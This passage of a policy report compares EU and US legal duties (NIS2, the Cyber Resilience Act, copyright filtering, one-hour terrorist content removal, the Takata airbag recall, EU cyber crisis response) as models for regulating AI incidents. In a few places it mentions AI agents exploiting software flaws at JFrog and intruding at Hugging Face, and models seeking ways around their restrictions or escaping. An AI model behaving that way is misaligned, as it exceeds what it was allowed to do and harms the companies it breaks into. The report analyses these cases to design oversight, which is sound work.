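Under NIS2, the authority or national response team should also reply to an early report within 24 hours where possible, according to the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. According to a recital in the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, member states should ensure that reporting does not take staff away from handling the incident.

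NIS2 covers some near misses, because an incident is reportable if it could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further in one respect by requiring manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities even if no serious harm has followed. Under both laws, authorities therefore receive warnings about events that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident would exclude.

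The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. It is unclear whether a misbehaving AI agent counts as a malicious actor. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in JFrog's software in July 2026, but the Act's reporting duty had not yet begun, so JFrog did not have to resolve this question. A later vendor might have to.

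Manufacturers file their reports through the Single Reporting Platform, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Six days before the duty began, ComplexDiscovery reported that the platform had no public web address, that companies would have to enter each report by hand, and that its counter could show a report as overdue before 72 hours had passed. The deadlines may have little force at first, because the provision on fines did not take effect early. On the face of the text, authorities cannot use it until 11 December 2027.

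### The duty to fix vulnerabilities

Reporting a vulnerability does not protect people who still use the product, so from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks they pose, including by providing security updates. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless they expect the product to be in use for a shorter time. They must also have procedures for receiving and handling vulnerability reports.

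This duty combines the two standards. The manufacturer must deal with the vulnerability, not just try to, but "without delay" sets no fixed deadline, and how quickly it must act depends on what a competent manufacturer could do. The 14-day limit for the final report starts only when a corrective measure is available, so it does not force anyone to release an untested patch. A manufacturer that is slow to develop a corrective measure gets longer to finish its report, but the authorities will already have its early warning and can press it to act.

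Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities even in products they sold before December 2027, but the duty to fix vulnerabilities will generally apply to those older products only if someone substantially modifies them. An authority may therefore learn about a dangerous flaw that this law does not require the manufacturer to repair.

A similar duty would work for some AI faults. A developer can close a hole in its test environment or revoke stolen credentials, much as a software company can patch a program. Removing a model's tendency to seek ways around its restrictions is much harder, because no single line of code causes it. A developer could realistically meet a legal duty to "remediate" the first kind of fault, but meeting it for the second might be impossible unless shutting down the model counted as a remedy.

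### Whether deadlines improve the response

Evidence on fixed deadlines is limited. Organisations report breaches in large numbers. Captain Compliance's *GDPR Enforcement Holds Firm as Data Breach Notifications Surge Across Europe* describes a survey by the law firm DLA Piper, which found that breach notifications across Europe rose by 22% in the year to late January 2026. But this increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or more cautious lawyers, and it does not measure the quality of the reports or what companies did next.

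The evidence for requiring disclosure is better than the evidence on its timing. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared American states before and after they adopted disclosure laws, and found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. Many of those laws had no fixed deadline, so the study supports telling victims but doesn't support any particular deadline.

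The individual cases give mixed evidence on short deadlines. Intesa's first report was almost empty even though it came nine months after the alert, so haste cannot explain what was missing. Rasle's account of employees keeping quiet suggests that a deadline tied to management's knowledge of an incident can delay the response, but this is one practitioner's observation. A short first deadline is easiest to justify when an early warning lets someone else act, for example by blocking an attack that is spreading, and harder to justify when the regulator can only file the report.

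EU legislators now think that the GDPR requires too many breach reports too quickly. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring organisations to notify regulators only when a breach is likely to pose a high risk to people. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported both changes in February 2026 (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*). National governments agreed their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and it keeps both changes (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). As of late November, negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had adopted its own position (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026), so the 72-hour limit still applies.

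The extra day seems harmless, since companies can already send incomplete reports. Raising the threshold is riskier, because the duty to report would depend more on the company's own view of how serious the breach was. Intesa's data protection officer concluded that the employee's searches were unlikely to pose a high risk, and the Garante disagreed. Under the proposed rule, the bank could have used the same conclusion to justify not reporting the breach at all.

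## Online platforms: best efforts on copyright, one hour for terrorist content

The strictest deadlines in EU data breach law are for sending reports. EU law on online platforms sets a deadline for ending the harm itself, but only for some material. If a copyright owner complains that a user has uploaded a pirated film to a video-sharing site, the site must remove the film quickly and make its "best efforts" to prevent it from being uploaded again. The site must remove a terrorist recruitment video within one hour of receiving a national authority's order.

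### How the copyright directive defines best efforts

Before the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a platform was generally liable for its users' infringements only if it knew about them and failed to act, or contributed to them in some other way. The directive reversed this for services that make money by sharing large amounts of copyright material uploaded by users. Under Article 17, *Use of protected content by online content-sharing service providers*, such a service is liable for unlicensed works on its site unless it can "demonstrate" that it:

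- made best efforts to obtain a licence
- made best efforts, "in accordance with high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep out specific works that copyright owners had given it the necessary information about
- acted "expeditiously" to remove a work after a properly supported notice, and made best efforts to prevent future uploads of it

The copyright owner therefore only has to show that the work appeared without a licence. The platform must then prove that it did enough, much as a British employer must after an accident.

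Contract law leaves the meaning of "best efforts" largely to judges, but the directive gives them more guidance. Under its preamble, they should consider whether the platform took every step a diligent operator would take, given the industry's best practices and how well the steps work. The duty must also be proportionate, and Article 17 lists the relevant factors as the size, type and audience of the service, the type of works, and whether effective tools exist and what they cost. A large video site that could afford software to match uploads against a film database would probably fall short if its staff only searched for titles. A small site for sewing patterns might do enough by removing whatever copyright owners reported, if no suitable software existed.

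The rules are lighter for services that have operated in the EU for less than three years and have an annual turnover below €10 million. They must seek licences and remove works after a notice, but they need not try to prevent new uploads unless they have more than 5 million visitors a month. Legislators considered a young company's reach as well as its revenue. A similar exemption for AI developers would also have to depend on what their systems can do, because a company with few customers could still run a dangerous model.

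### The Commission's 2021 guidance

The European Commission's June 2021 guidance on Article 17 confirmed that "best efforts" is a concept of EU law with one meaning in every member state, according to *Commission unveils Article 17 Guidance* (2021). This matters because the directive's official translations differ. The German text, for example, requires *alle Anstrengungen*, or "all efforts", which sounds stricter than the English. Wolters Kluwer's *Assessing the translations of Article 17 DCDSM* describes research into how such differences could affect national laws.

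The guidance also covers which uploads to block before anyone has seen them. Platforms should in principle automatically block only "manifestly infringing" uploads, such as an exact copy of a whole film. A review containing short clips might be lawful, so it should normally go online, and the copyright owner can complain afterwards.

An exception applies to works that owners have "earmarked" because unauthorised copies could cause them significant economic harm, such as a film that has not yet reached cinemas. Platforms should take particular care with these, which may mean having a person check an upload before it appears. According to IRIS Merlin, a database on media law, a platform that disregards information from owners, including earmarks, should be presumed not to have made its best efforts until it proves otherwise. The guidance is not binding, but it gives platforms a clearer idea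 of the evidence they would need.

COMMUNIA, which campaigns for wider access to creative works, argued in *A closer look at the final Commission guidance* that platforms have an incentive "to err on the side of removal" and so block legitimate uploads. The incentives do seem lopsided, because a platform may owe damages for leaving a pirated film online, but few users will sue over a blocked parody.

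### Poland's challenge

Poland asked the CJEU to annul the duties to prevent uploads, arguing that they violated users' freedom of expression because platforms could fulfil them only with automatic filters, which would also block lawful material. Poland also complained that the directive had no clear rules on how platforms should carry out these duties, giving platforms "carte blanche" to install such filters.

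The judges agreed with part of this argument in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). They found that large platforms would in practice have to filter uploads, and noted that the EU institutions could not name an alternative when asked at the hearing. Filtering restricted freedom of expression, and the legislature was responsible for that restriction even though private companies would operate the filters.

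The CJEU nevertheless upheld Article 17. It held that a law restricting a fundamental right can use open wording to keep pace with changing circumstances. Leaving the choice of measures to platforms may even be necessary to respect their freedom to conduct a business, because each can choose what suits its resources. Poland had suggested keeping only the duties to seek licences and to remove works after a notice. The judges accepted that Poland's proposal would restrict speech less, but found that it would protect copyright less effectively.

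The ruling depended on the directive's safeguards for lawful speech:

- Platforms must not block lawful uploads, and a filter that cannot adequately distinguish them from unlawful ones is unacceptable.
- Users have a right to quote, criticise, review, caricature, parody and imitate works, and platforms must tell users about the copyright exceptions.
- A platform is liable for failing to keep a work out only if the owner has supplied the relevant information.
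- Platforms have no general duty to monitor, so they need not block material if they would have to make their own legal assessment to know that it was unlawful.
- Users can complain to the platform, have a person review its decision, and take the dispute to an outside body or a court.
- The Commission must discuss good practice with platforms, copyright owners and users' groups, and issue guidance.

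The judges pointed out that the directive requires only best efforts to keep unlawful works out, but the first safeguard, which protects lawful uploads, prescribes "a specific result to be achieved". If a platform cannot fulfil both duties, protecting lawful uploads should therefore take priority.

No platform can achieve that result every time, because software cannot reliably recognise a parody. The judges seem to have expected some mistakes, since they relied on the complaint procedures to correct them. They did not assess any particular filter, so national courts still have to decide how many errors are too many.

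This ruling suggests that an EU law could impose a best-efforts duty on AI developers without listing every measure. But Poland was defending users' speech, and the duty concerned liability to copyright owners, so the CJEU did not have to decide whether "best efforts" would give a company fair warning before a regulator fined it.

### One hour to remove terrorist content

The rule for terrorist content comes from *Regulation (EU) 2021/784*, which has applied since June 2022. It covers services that store users' material and make it available to the public in the EU, including social media, video sites and file-sharing services. According to Albus's *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, it was the first EU law to set binding rules on how such companies moderate illegal content.

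A national authority, which can be a police force or regulator, starts the process by issuing a removal order. The regulation does not require a court's approval. The order must give the exact web address and explain why the material counts as terrorist content. The company must then remove the material or block access to it throughout the EU "as soon as possible and in any event within one hour". Except in an emergency, the authority must explain the procedure to a company at least 12 hours before sending it a first order.

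Two kinds of excuse postpone the company's duty without cancelling it. The company may be unable to comply because of *force majeure* or practical impossibility that is not its fault, including a justifiable technical or operational problem. The order may also contain obvious errors or too little information. In either case the company must inform the authority without undue delay, and the hour starts when the obstacle has gone or the authority has clarified the order. If a power cut disabled a company's servers overnight, the company would still have to remove the video within an hour of the servers' recovery.

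Member states set the penalties, but they must allow fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for systematic or persistent failure to meet the one-hour limit. Authorities must consider whether a failure was intentional or negligent, how serious it was and what the company had done to comply, so a single late removal may lead only to a warning.

The regulation imposes a duty of effort for material that no order has identified. An authority can decide that a service is "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because the service has received at least two final removal orders in 12 months. The service must then take measures that effectively reduce its exposure. It can choose the measures, but they must be proportionate to its size, finances and technical capabilities. If they are inadequate, the authority can require the service to do more, but cannot require it to use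 automated tools.

### How often companies comply

In late November 2026 the Commission published its evaluation of the regulation, which was due in June 2024. Member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, or about 85 a month, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism*. Agence Europe counted 349 orders between June 2022 and the end of 2023, or about 18 a month. National figures vary widely. Ireland's police issued one order in 2025, and the content was removed, according to the Irish Examiner.

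As of April 2025, companies had taken down terrorist content in 92% of cases after an order, but this figure does not show how many met the one-hour limit. In Germany, by contrast, companies failed to carry out only 0.8% of the 245 orders police issued in 2025, or about two, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). Some of the material stayed online despite a duty of result and large fines. One reason may be that authorities have few practical ways to penalise companies without a representative in the EU.

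Authorities also sent almost 190,000 referrals, more than 50 for every order. A referral alerts a company to possible terrorist content, and the company decides whether the material breaks its own rules. Most of the authorities' requests therefore have no legal deadline.

### Why removal and prevention have different standards

Both laws treat removing a known item more strictly than keeping similar material off the site.

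| | Copyright | Terrorist content |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the material | Copyright owner | National authority |
| Removing it | "Expeditiously" after a notice | Within one hour of an order |
| Preventing more of it | Best efforts | Effective and proportionate measures, if the service is "exposed" |
| If the company fails | Liability to the copyright owner | Penalties, with fines of up to 4% of turnover for systematic failure |

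A company can delete a video at a known address on its own servers, so there is little reason to require only best efforts. It cannot be sure, however, of recognising every altered copy that users might upload later. The difference between "expeditiously" and one hour probably reflects who has judged the material, as well as the danger. A platform needs time to check a copyright notice because it comes from a private party with its own interests, whereas a removal order comes from an authority that has already decided the material is illegal.

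Legislators could divide an AI developer's duties in the same way. They could require it to disable a named account, or a named model on its own servers, within an hour of an official order. The order would have to be precise, because finding every related model takes a search. OpenAI missed one version when it shut down its prototype's family of models in July 2026. A developer would therefore find it harder to guarantee compliance with an order to shut down "all derivatives" than with one listing each model.

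Preventing a recurrence would be harder for an AI developer than for a video site. The site's software can check uploads against a copy of the film from the copyright owner, but nobody can give a developer an equivalent reference for an escape method that an agent hasn't used yet.

A third option is to require a minimum success rate. In May 2026 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, accepted a commitment from the social network X to assess reports of suspected illegal terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average. X must also assess at least 85% of them within 48 hours, and send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. The 85% target makes the result measurable while allowing for individual failures. A similar target could work for AI companies that receive thousands of reports of misuse, but not for rare incidents in which a single failure could be disastrous.

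### Whether short deadlines cause excessive removal

Critics of hard deadlines argue that a company facing a large fine will delete content before judging whether it is illegal. France's Constitutional Council accepted this argument in June 2020, when it struck down the main parts of a law on online hate. The law gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal content after a user's complaint. The Council thought platforms would delete reported material whether or not it was illegal, because they had little time to judge it and could be penalized for the first mistake. It also rejected a one-hour limit for terrorist content, because a platform could not get a court ruling before it had to comply. In 2022, however, it upheld the French law implementing the EU regulation, because that law included a fast appeal to a court.

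*Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, found a risk of excessive removal under the EU regulation itself. It also found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right material often receives less scrutiny. The report is based mainly on interviews with 62 practitioners and experts, which can show why companies remove too much but cannot establish the amount of lawful material removed.

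German figures suggest that the authorities themselves make mistakes. In 2025 the German police reviewed 28 foreign orders to German companies, and six were withdrawn after objections, according to Head Topics. The sample is small, and some withdrawals may have been due to technical errors.

This evidence does not show that the one-hour limit is the main cause of excessive removal. A company that receives an order has to remove only the material at the listed address, which the authority has already judged illegal. The company has more reason to remove too much when it must decide for itself what is illegal, as it does under the effort duties to filter for copyright and to reduce its exposure to terrorist content. The risk of excessive removal therefore seems to depend more on who makes the judgement, and on whether removing too much has consequences as well as removing too little, than on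 whether the law requires effort or a result.

The regulation makes wrongful removals easier to reverse. Companies must keep removed material for six months. If an order comes from another country, the company or the user has 48 hours to ask the authority in the company's home country to review it, and that authority must decide within 72 hours. If it finds that the order seriously violates the law, the company must restore the material immediately.

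A law on emergency AI shutdowns could adopt this procedure by requiring the developer to preserve the model and restore it if the order proved unjustified. But wrongly shutting down a model could do more harm before it was reversed than wrongly removing a video. A hospital that relied on the model might have to manage without it for several days, so officials would need to consider such users before issuing the order.

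## Vehicle recalls: the Takata airbags

A carmaker cannot repair a recalled car until the owner makes it available, whereas a platform can delete a video from its own servers. American recall law therefore makes the carmaker guarantee the steps it controls, such as notifying the owner and offering a free repair. The recall of airbags from the Japanese supplier Takata, the largest in the country's history, shows how far those steps can go towards getting every car repaired.

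### What a carmaker owes after finding a defect

A carmaker must report a defect to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five working days of deciding that it affects safety. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), the carmaker then has 60 days to post a letter to registered owners, even if it cannot offer a repair yet. Both are duties to achieve a result, although the carmaker only has to write to owners whose names and addresses are "reasonably ascertainable".

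The carmaker must also remedy the defect free of charge. Under the U.S. Code, it can repair the vehicle, replace it with an equivalent one, or refund the price minus depreciation. If it chooses a repair but does not complete it adequately within a reasonable time, it must provide a replacement or refund. Taking more than 60 days after the owner brings in the vehicle is evidence of unreasonable delay, which the company must rebut. An owner who brings in a car is therefore entitled to a result, either a safe vehicle or money.

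This duty applies only when the owner presents the vehicle, and NHTSA has no power to make owners do so. The 60 days do not start if the owner arrives before the repair date in the carmaker's letter. The U.S. Code defines that date as the earliest when parts and facilities can reasonably be expected to be available. NHTSA can reject the date, but during a real shortage an owner may wait months before the carmaker is late.

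The law also places result duties on some other companies that control recalled cars. Dealers cannot sell a new car with an unrepaired defect, and rental companies must stop renting out recalled cars within 24 hours of receiving notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. Used-car dealers have no such duty under federal law.

### The defect and the shortage of parts

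An airbag inflator contains a propellant that burns to fill the bag during a crash. Takata used a form of ammonium nitrate that can degrade after years of heat and humidity. It may then burn so fast that it bursts its metal canister and fires fragments at the people in the car.

Honda began the first recall in November 2008, when Takata thought the cause was a manufacturing fault at one factory. The recalls grew as that explanation changed. In November 2014 NHTSA demanded that Takata formally report a defect in its driver's airbags, but the company refused and did not admit the defect until May 2015. By that autumn, exploding inflators had killed seven people in the United States and injured at least 92, according to NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A; Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (2015). Twelve vehicle manufacturers were recalling about 23 million inflators. The recalls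 eventually covered 67 million inflators and 19 manufacturers.

Repairs started slowly. By November 2014, nine carmakers had fixed only about 6% of the affected vehicles, Insurance Journal (2014) reported. One reason was that an inflator made for one model may not fit another, as an NHTSA official explained in *Takata Recall Update*. Takata also could not make enough inflators. Even at the higher output it expected by October 2015, it would have needed at least 27 months to supply the American recalls, and other countries needed parts too. Three competitors were by then supplying about 70% of the inflators for its replacement kits.

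Some carmakers installed new Takata inflators of the same type as a stopgap. These were safer than the old ones because they had not yet degraded, but the carmakers would have to replace them again later.

NHTSA issued its order before anyone had established the root cause, and it acknowledged that the cause might never be found. But it knew enough about which inflators were rupturing to require their replacement. A regulator could likewise require an AI developer to withdraw a dangerous system before anyone could explain its behaviour.

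### The coordinated remedy programme

NHTSA based its programme on the TREAD Act of 2000, which lets the agency make manufacturers speed up a recall. According to NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the agency must first find that delay would risk death or serious injury, that more parts or repair facilities could reasonably speed up the work, and that the manufacturer is otherwise unlikely to finish within a reasonable time. NHTSA had never used this power before. In June 2015 it had described the separate recalls as a "patch-work solution" that might not deal with the danger quickly enough.

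The order of November 2015 ranked vehicles mainly by the age of the inflator, the climate where the car had been, and whether the inflator was on the driver's side. Each carmaker had to follow this schedule:

| Priority group | Vehicles, in general | Enough parts by | Target for completing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model year 2008 or earlier, from hot and humid regions, with a recalled driver's inflator | 31 March 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
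| 2 | Others with a recalled driver's inflator, and some from humid regions with riskier passenger inflators | 30 September 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
| 3 | The remaining vehicles, with lower-risk passenger inflators | 31 December 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
| 4 | Vehicles with a stopgap driver's inflator | No date | 31 December 2019 |

The order said that carmakers "shall ensure" a sufficient supply of parts by the dates in the third column, but called the completion dates only a "target deadline". This difference matches what the carmakers controlled. They could buy inflators from Takata's competitors, but they could not force owners to visit a dealer.

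Carmakers still had to make an effort to meet the completion target. Within 90 days they had to submit a plan for maximising repairs, and NHTSA could demand information "demonstrating the reasonableness of the efforts" they had made. NHTSA could also grant reasonable extensions to the supply dates. In a later amendment, it cited that power, its enforcement discretion and its authority to settle civil penalties.

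NHTSA extended the programme to 19 carmakers in late 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the carmakers now had to certify when they had enough parts to begin repairs, which made their duty to supply parts easier to check.

Takata also had to pay for an independent monitor, the lawyer John Buretta. He could recommend changes and seek information from the companies, which had a duty to help him. The government kept the final decision, as it does in the unified command for an oil spill.

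### Completion rates

The figures below use different groups of vehicles and inflators, so they show only the general trend. The first comes from before the programme.

| Date | Share completed | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | About 6% | Vehicles recalled by nine carmakers |
| November 2017 | 57% | 43.1 million inflators |
| December 2018 | About 67% | 50 million inflators |
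| December 2020 | 79% | Inflators in the first ten of what were by then 12 priority groups |

The 2017 figure comes from the Associated Press' *Report shows Takata recall still moving slowly* (2017). The 2018 figure is derived from the 16.7 million unrepaired inflators reported in Insurance Journal's *16.7 Million Recalled Takata Air Bags Still Unrepaired and on U.S. Roads* (2018). The 2020 figure comes from the monitor's fourth report, *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020). Its totals include inflators that carmakers had "otherwise accounted for", so part of the progress came from old cars being scrapped.

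Some carmakers completed far more of their recalls than others. By December 2020, 13 of the 19 had completed at least 70%, seven at least 80% and only one more than 90%, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had reached about 95% by February 2026, according to The Independent's *Urgent ‘do not drive’ warning issued to owners of 225,000 older vehicles*.

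CARFAX's *225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags* (2026) reported that more than 5 million recalled cars were still unrepaired in February 2026. A later CARFAX count, in CarDealershipGuy News' *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*, was 4.8 million, or roughly 12% of the more than 40 million vehicles recalled. The inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured more than 400.

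For ordinary vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, NHTSA found an average completion rate of 65.8%. The rate is about 87% for vehicles up to three years old but falls as cars age, are resold and their owners stop using the manufacturer's dealers. Most Takata cars were old, and Buretta found that most other recalls of similarly aged vehicles do not reach 60%. Eighteen months after launch, the Takata recalls had more than double the completion rates of comparable recalls.

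Buretta was assessing a programme he had helped to run, and the Takata recalls received unusual publicity because people had died, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to the programme. But the monitor's trials of particular methods are better evidence that carmakers could do more than post a letter.

### How carmakers reached more owners

In 2016 most of the carmakers contacted owners infrequently, mainly by post and only in English. Their letters often described the defect in technical language, and some owners thought the airbag might merely fail to inflate. NHTSA reports that words like "kill" and "explode" prompted more repairs than "defective" or "faulty".

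Many letters also went to the wrong person. Once a recall had passed 60% completion, registration records were inaccurate for about half of the remaining vehicles. When one carmaker used insurers' records instead, between 13% and 20% of owners got the repair after each mailing, compared with less than 2% when it used registration data. Letters carrying the logo of a state's motor vehicle department doubled or tripled repair rates. By November 2020 such letters had gone to more than 6.5 million owners in 18 states.

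Visiting owners at home was expensive but effective. In the monitor's first trial, in Houston, 85% of the owners whom canvassers reached booked a repair. Mobile repair, in which a technician comes to the owner, accounted for 75% of completed repairs in trials that offered it. A clear warning could also help. After Ford told owners of certain 2006 Ranger pickups to stop driving them, the repair rate rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% in October, according to The Financial Express' *Automakers boost Takata air bag recall completion rates*.

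Carmakers therefore had some control over whether owners brought in their cars. This makes it harder for a company to defend a low completion rate by saying that it sent the required letters. The trials also changed what could be expected of a competent carmaker, much as the seabed judges said that diligent measures may become inadequate as knowledge improves.

### What coordination achieved and where it fell short

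The programme made it easier to compare risks and share methods across the industry than separate recalls would have. Carmakers ranked their vehicles using common risk factors and learned from one another's trials through working groups. State agencies and insurers could deal with several manufacturers through one contact. However, each carmaker still bought its own inflators and prepared its own list of priority vehicles, and NHTSA's order did not exempt the companies from competition law.

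The recalls also continued after Takata went bankrupt in 2017, because both Takata and the carmakers owed car owners a remedy. If Takata alone had owed that duty, owners would have depended on an insolvent company. A similar problem could arise if a small AI developer went out of business after many businesses had built its model into their products.

The programme missed its first completion target. Twelve carmakers had until the end of 2017 to replace about 19.5 million of the most dangerous inflators, but around 6.2 million were still unaccounted for in June 2018, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Wants Automakers to Show Takata Repair Plans* (2018). The Transportation Department's Inspector General audited NHTSA's oversight that year and made six recommendations, including a risk-based process for monitoring what manufacturers reported. Occupational Health & Safety's *DOT Inspector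 General Questions NHTSA's Management of Airbag Recalls* (2018) reported that NHTSA fully accepted only three. In 2020 Buretta found that most carmakers still had not made mobile repair and similar help widely available.

Australia's recall reached 99.9% completion after authorities stopped owners from registering unrepaired cars. This suggests that a recall can come close to a guaranteed result if owners also have a duty to act. On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, who manages a compensation fund for Takata's victims, asked American states and territories to adopt a similar rule. ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads* reports that he wants owners to complete the recall before they can renew a registration, pass a periodic inspection or transfer a title. Such a rule could be hard on people who need their cars for work, so it would be fairer if carmakers also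 had to offer mobile repairs or loan cars.

### After a missed target

NHTSA does not appear to have fined any carmaker for missing the 2017 completion target. In July 2018 it called on the companies to publish their repair plans. Takata had agreed in 2015 to civil penalties of up to $200 million, but these were for failing to report the defect in time and giving NHTSA poor information, not for slow repairs.

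As a step between asking for a plan and imposing a fine, NHTSA can hold a hearing on whether a manufacturer has "reasonably met" its duty to provide a remedy. If it finds that the manufacturer has not, it must order the company to take specified action. For example, it could order a carmaker that had relied on outdated addresses to obtain better data and contact the owners again. The carmaker would then have to complete those steps, not just try to, even though it could not guarantee that every owner would respond.

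Comparing companies can help a regulator judge effort. Among seven carmakers that tried to get used cars repaired while the cars were on sale, completion rates ranged from 4% to 41%, and a regulator could ask the company at 4% to explain its low rate. But NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recall Completion Rates* warns against comparing overall rates between manufacturers, because vehicle age and parts shortages differ. Automatic fines for low rates would also give companies a reason to avoid recalling old cars. A regulator should be careful not to discourage early recalls like the one in November 2026, when Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles with a different kind of Takata inflator before any had ruptured, according to The Business Times' *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*.

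A completion target would make little sense for an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers. For copies that users have downloaded, a law could require the developer to release a fix by a fixed date and to make and document serious efforts to get users to install it. Those efforts might achieve less than a car recall, because downloaded models, unlike cars, are not registered with a government office.

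## Coordinated response: cyber crises and AI incidents

After an intrusion by an AI agent, it may not be clear at first who developed the agent, whereas in a car recall the manufacturer is known from the start. The developer, the victim and the authorities may each hold part of the evidence without knowing what the others have. In July 2026, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were the intruders, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

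Reporting duties give an authority the facts, but they do not settle who makes decisions, who helps the victim or who warns other companies that might be affected next. A coordinated response arrangement is an agreed structure for assigning these tasks. The EU has a detailed one for cyberattacks, while the arrangements for AI incidents are newer and mostly voluntary.

### The EU's three levels of cyber response

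The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) sets out who should do what when a cyber incident causes more disruption than a member state can handle or has a significant impact on at least two member states. The Blueprint is a non-binding recommendation, but it builds on structures that the NIS2 directive already requires. Each member state must have at least one computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a cyber crisis authority and a national plan for large-scale incidents.

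| Level | Main body | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Network of national CSIRTs | Exchange evidence, find the cause, suggest remedies |
| Operational | EU-CyCLONe, a network of national cyber crisis authorities | Assess the consequences, propose measures, brief politicians |
| Political | Council of the EU, where national ministers meet | Coordinate governments, decide on diplomatic responses |

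A ransomware attack in September 2025 is a useful case for tracing these steps. It hit Collins Aerospace, an American company whose check-in and boarding software is shared by many airlines. The attack disrupted airports in Brussels, Berlin and Dublin and London's Heathrow, and staff had to check in passengers by hand.

Under the Blueprint, the national CSIRTs respond first to such an attack, helping the affected airports and sharing technical evidence through their network. The network also advises EU-CyCLONe on whether the incident may count as large-scale. EU-CyCLONe then assesses the wider consequences (such as stranded passengers), proposes measures and briefs the Council. If the attack became a crisis across several sectors, the country holding the Council's presidency could activate the EU's general crisis procedure and convene roundtables of governments and EU bodies.

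Each network decides for itself when to activate, so the technicians don't have to wait for the crisis managers. National governments keep primary responsibility throughout. Neither network can give orders to an airline or a software company, so any such order has to come from a national authority.

*EU cyber crisis management 2.0*, by CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU institutions' own systems, describes the arrangement as "fairly complicated and possibly overwhelming to the non-initiate". Practice should help, and the Blueprint calls for a yearly programme of exercises. It also calls for a test of the Blueprint itself, including its political level, at the next Cyber Europe, a large simulation that ENISA organises. EU-CyCLONe is asked to agree on a common severity scale by June 2027, so that "serious" means the same thing in every country.

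### Borrowing responders from the EU reserve

A country can use shared information only if it has specialists to act on it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), the EU therefore hires private security firms to form a reserve of responders.

In the Collins example, Brussels Airport could not request this help itself, but Belgium's CSIRT or crisis authority could do so on its behalf. The request must describe the likely impact, the help needed and the steps already taken. The authority qualifies only if it has taken "all appropriate measures" to limit the damage, which is an effort duty. The reserve's managers must reply within 48 hours, which is a result duty, although it covers only the reply. The Blueprint says responders should deploy within 24 hours of a request, but the Act allows 48 hours for the reply alone.

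If several countries ask at once, the managers prioritise requests by factors such as the severity of the incident, the risk that it will spread across borders and the importance of the organisation affected. A country that receives support must report on the results and lessons within two months after the support ends. If nobody needs the responders, the EU can use the time it has paid for on preparation, such as training and exercises.

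SecurityCareers.help's *ENISA Takes the Helm* reports that the Commission gave ENISA €36 million over three years to run the reserve, or about €12 million a year for the whole EU. That could pay for specialist teams at a few important sites, but not for rebuilding systems across the EU.

The Act also lets ENISA review the causes of a major incident and the response to it, if the Commission or EU-CyCLONe requests a review and the countries concerned approve. The reviews are meant to draw lessons, not to decide who is liable. The need for approval is a weakness, because a government whose own agencies performed badly could refuse.

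Some AI incidents would fit into this system. The Blueprint defines an incident as an event that compromises data, or services that depend on computer systems. An AI agent breaking into a company's network would qualify, but a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm would not. The reserve can help only organisations in sectors that NIS2 covers. NIS2 does not list AI development as a separate sector, so a developer would have to qualify as something else, such as a cloud provider.

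### A smaller model: disclosing software flaws

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a procedure for handling a single software flaw. The person who finds the flaw tells the vendor privately, because attackers could exploit it before a patch exists. The two agree on a publication date, and the vendor releases a patch. The finder then publishes the details so that users know to install the patch and other engineers can learn from the mistake.

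Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If the vendor releases a patch within that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can update. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has only seven days to release a patch. The team cannot make the vendor repair anything, but it can put pressure on the vendor by controlling when to publish. This doesn't require anyone to guarantee a repair whose difficulty nobody knows in advance.

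Sometimes the person who finds a security flaw cannot reach the vendor, or the flaw affects dozens of products. NIS2 therefore requires each member state to appoint one of its CSIRTs as a coordinator, which can track down the vendors, help the finder and negotiate a disclosure date that suits everyone.

OpenAI followed the first part of this procedure when it reported the flaw in JFrog's software on 6 July. The report helped JFrog protect its customers, but the procedure has no step for warning other companies about the agents that found the flaw.

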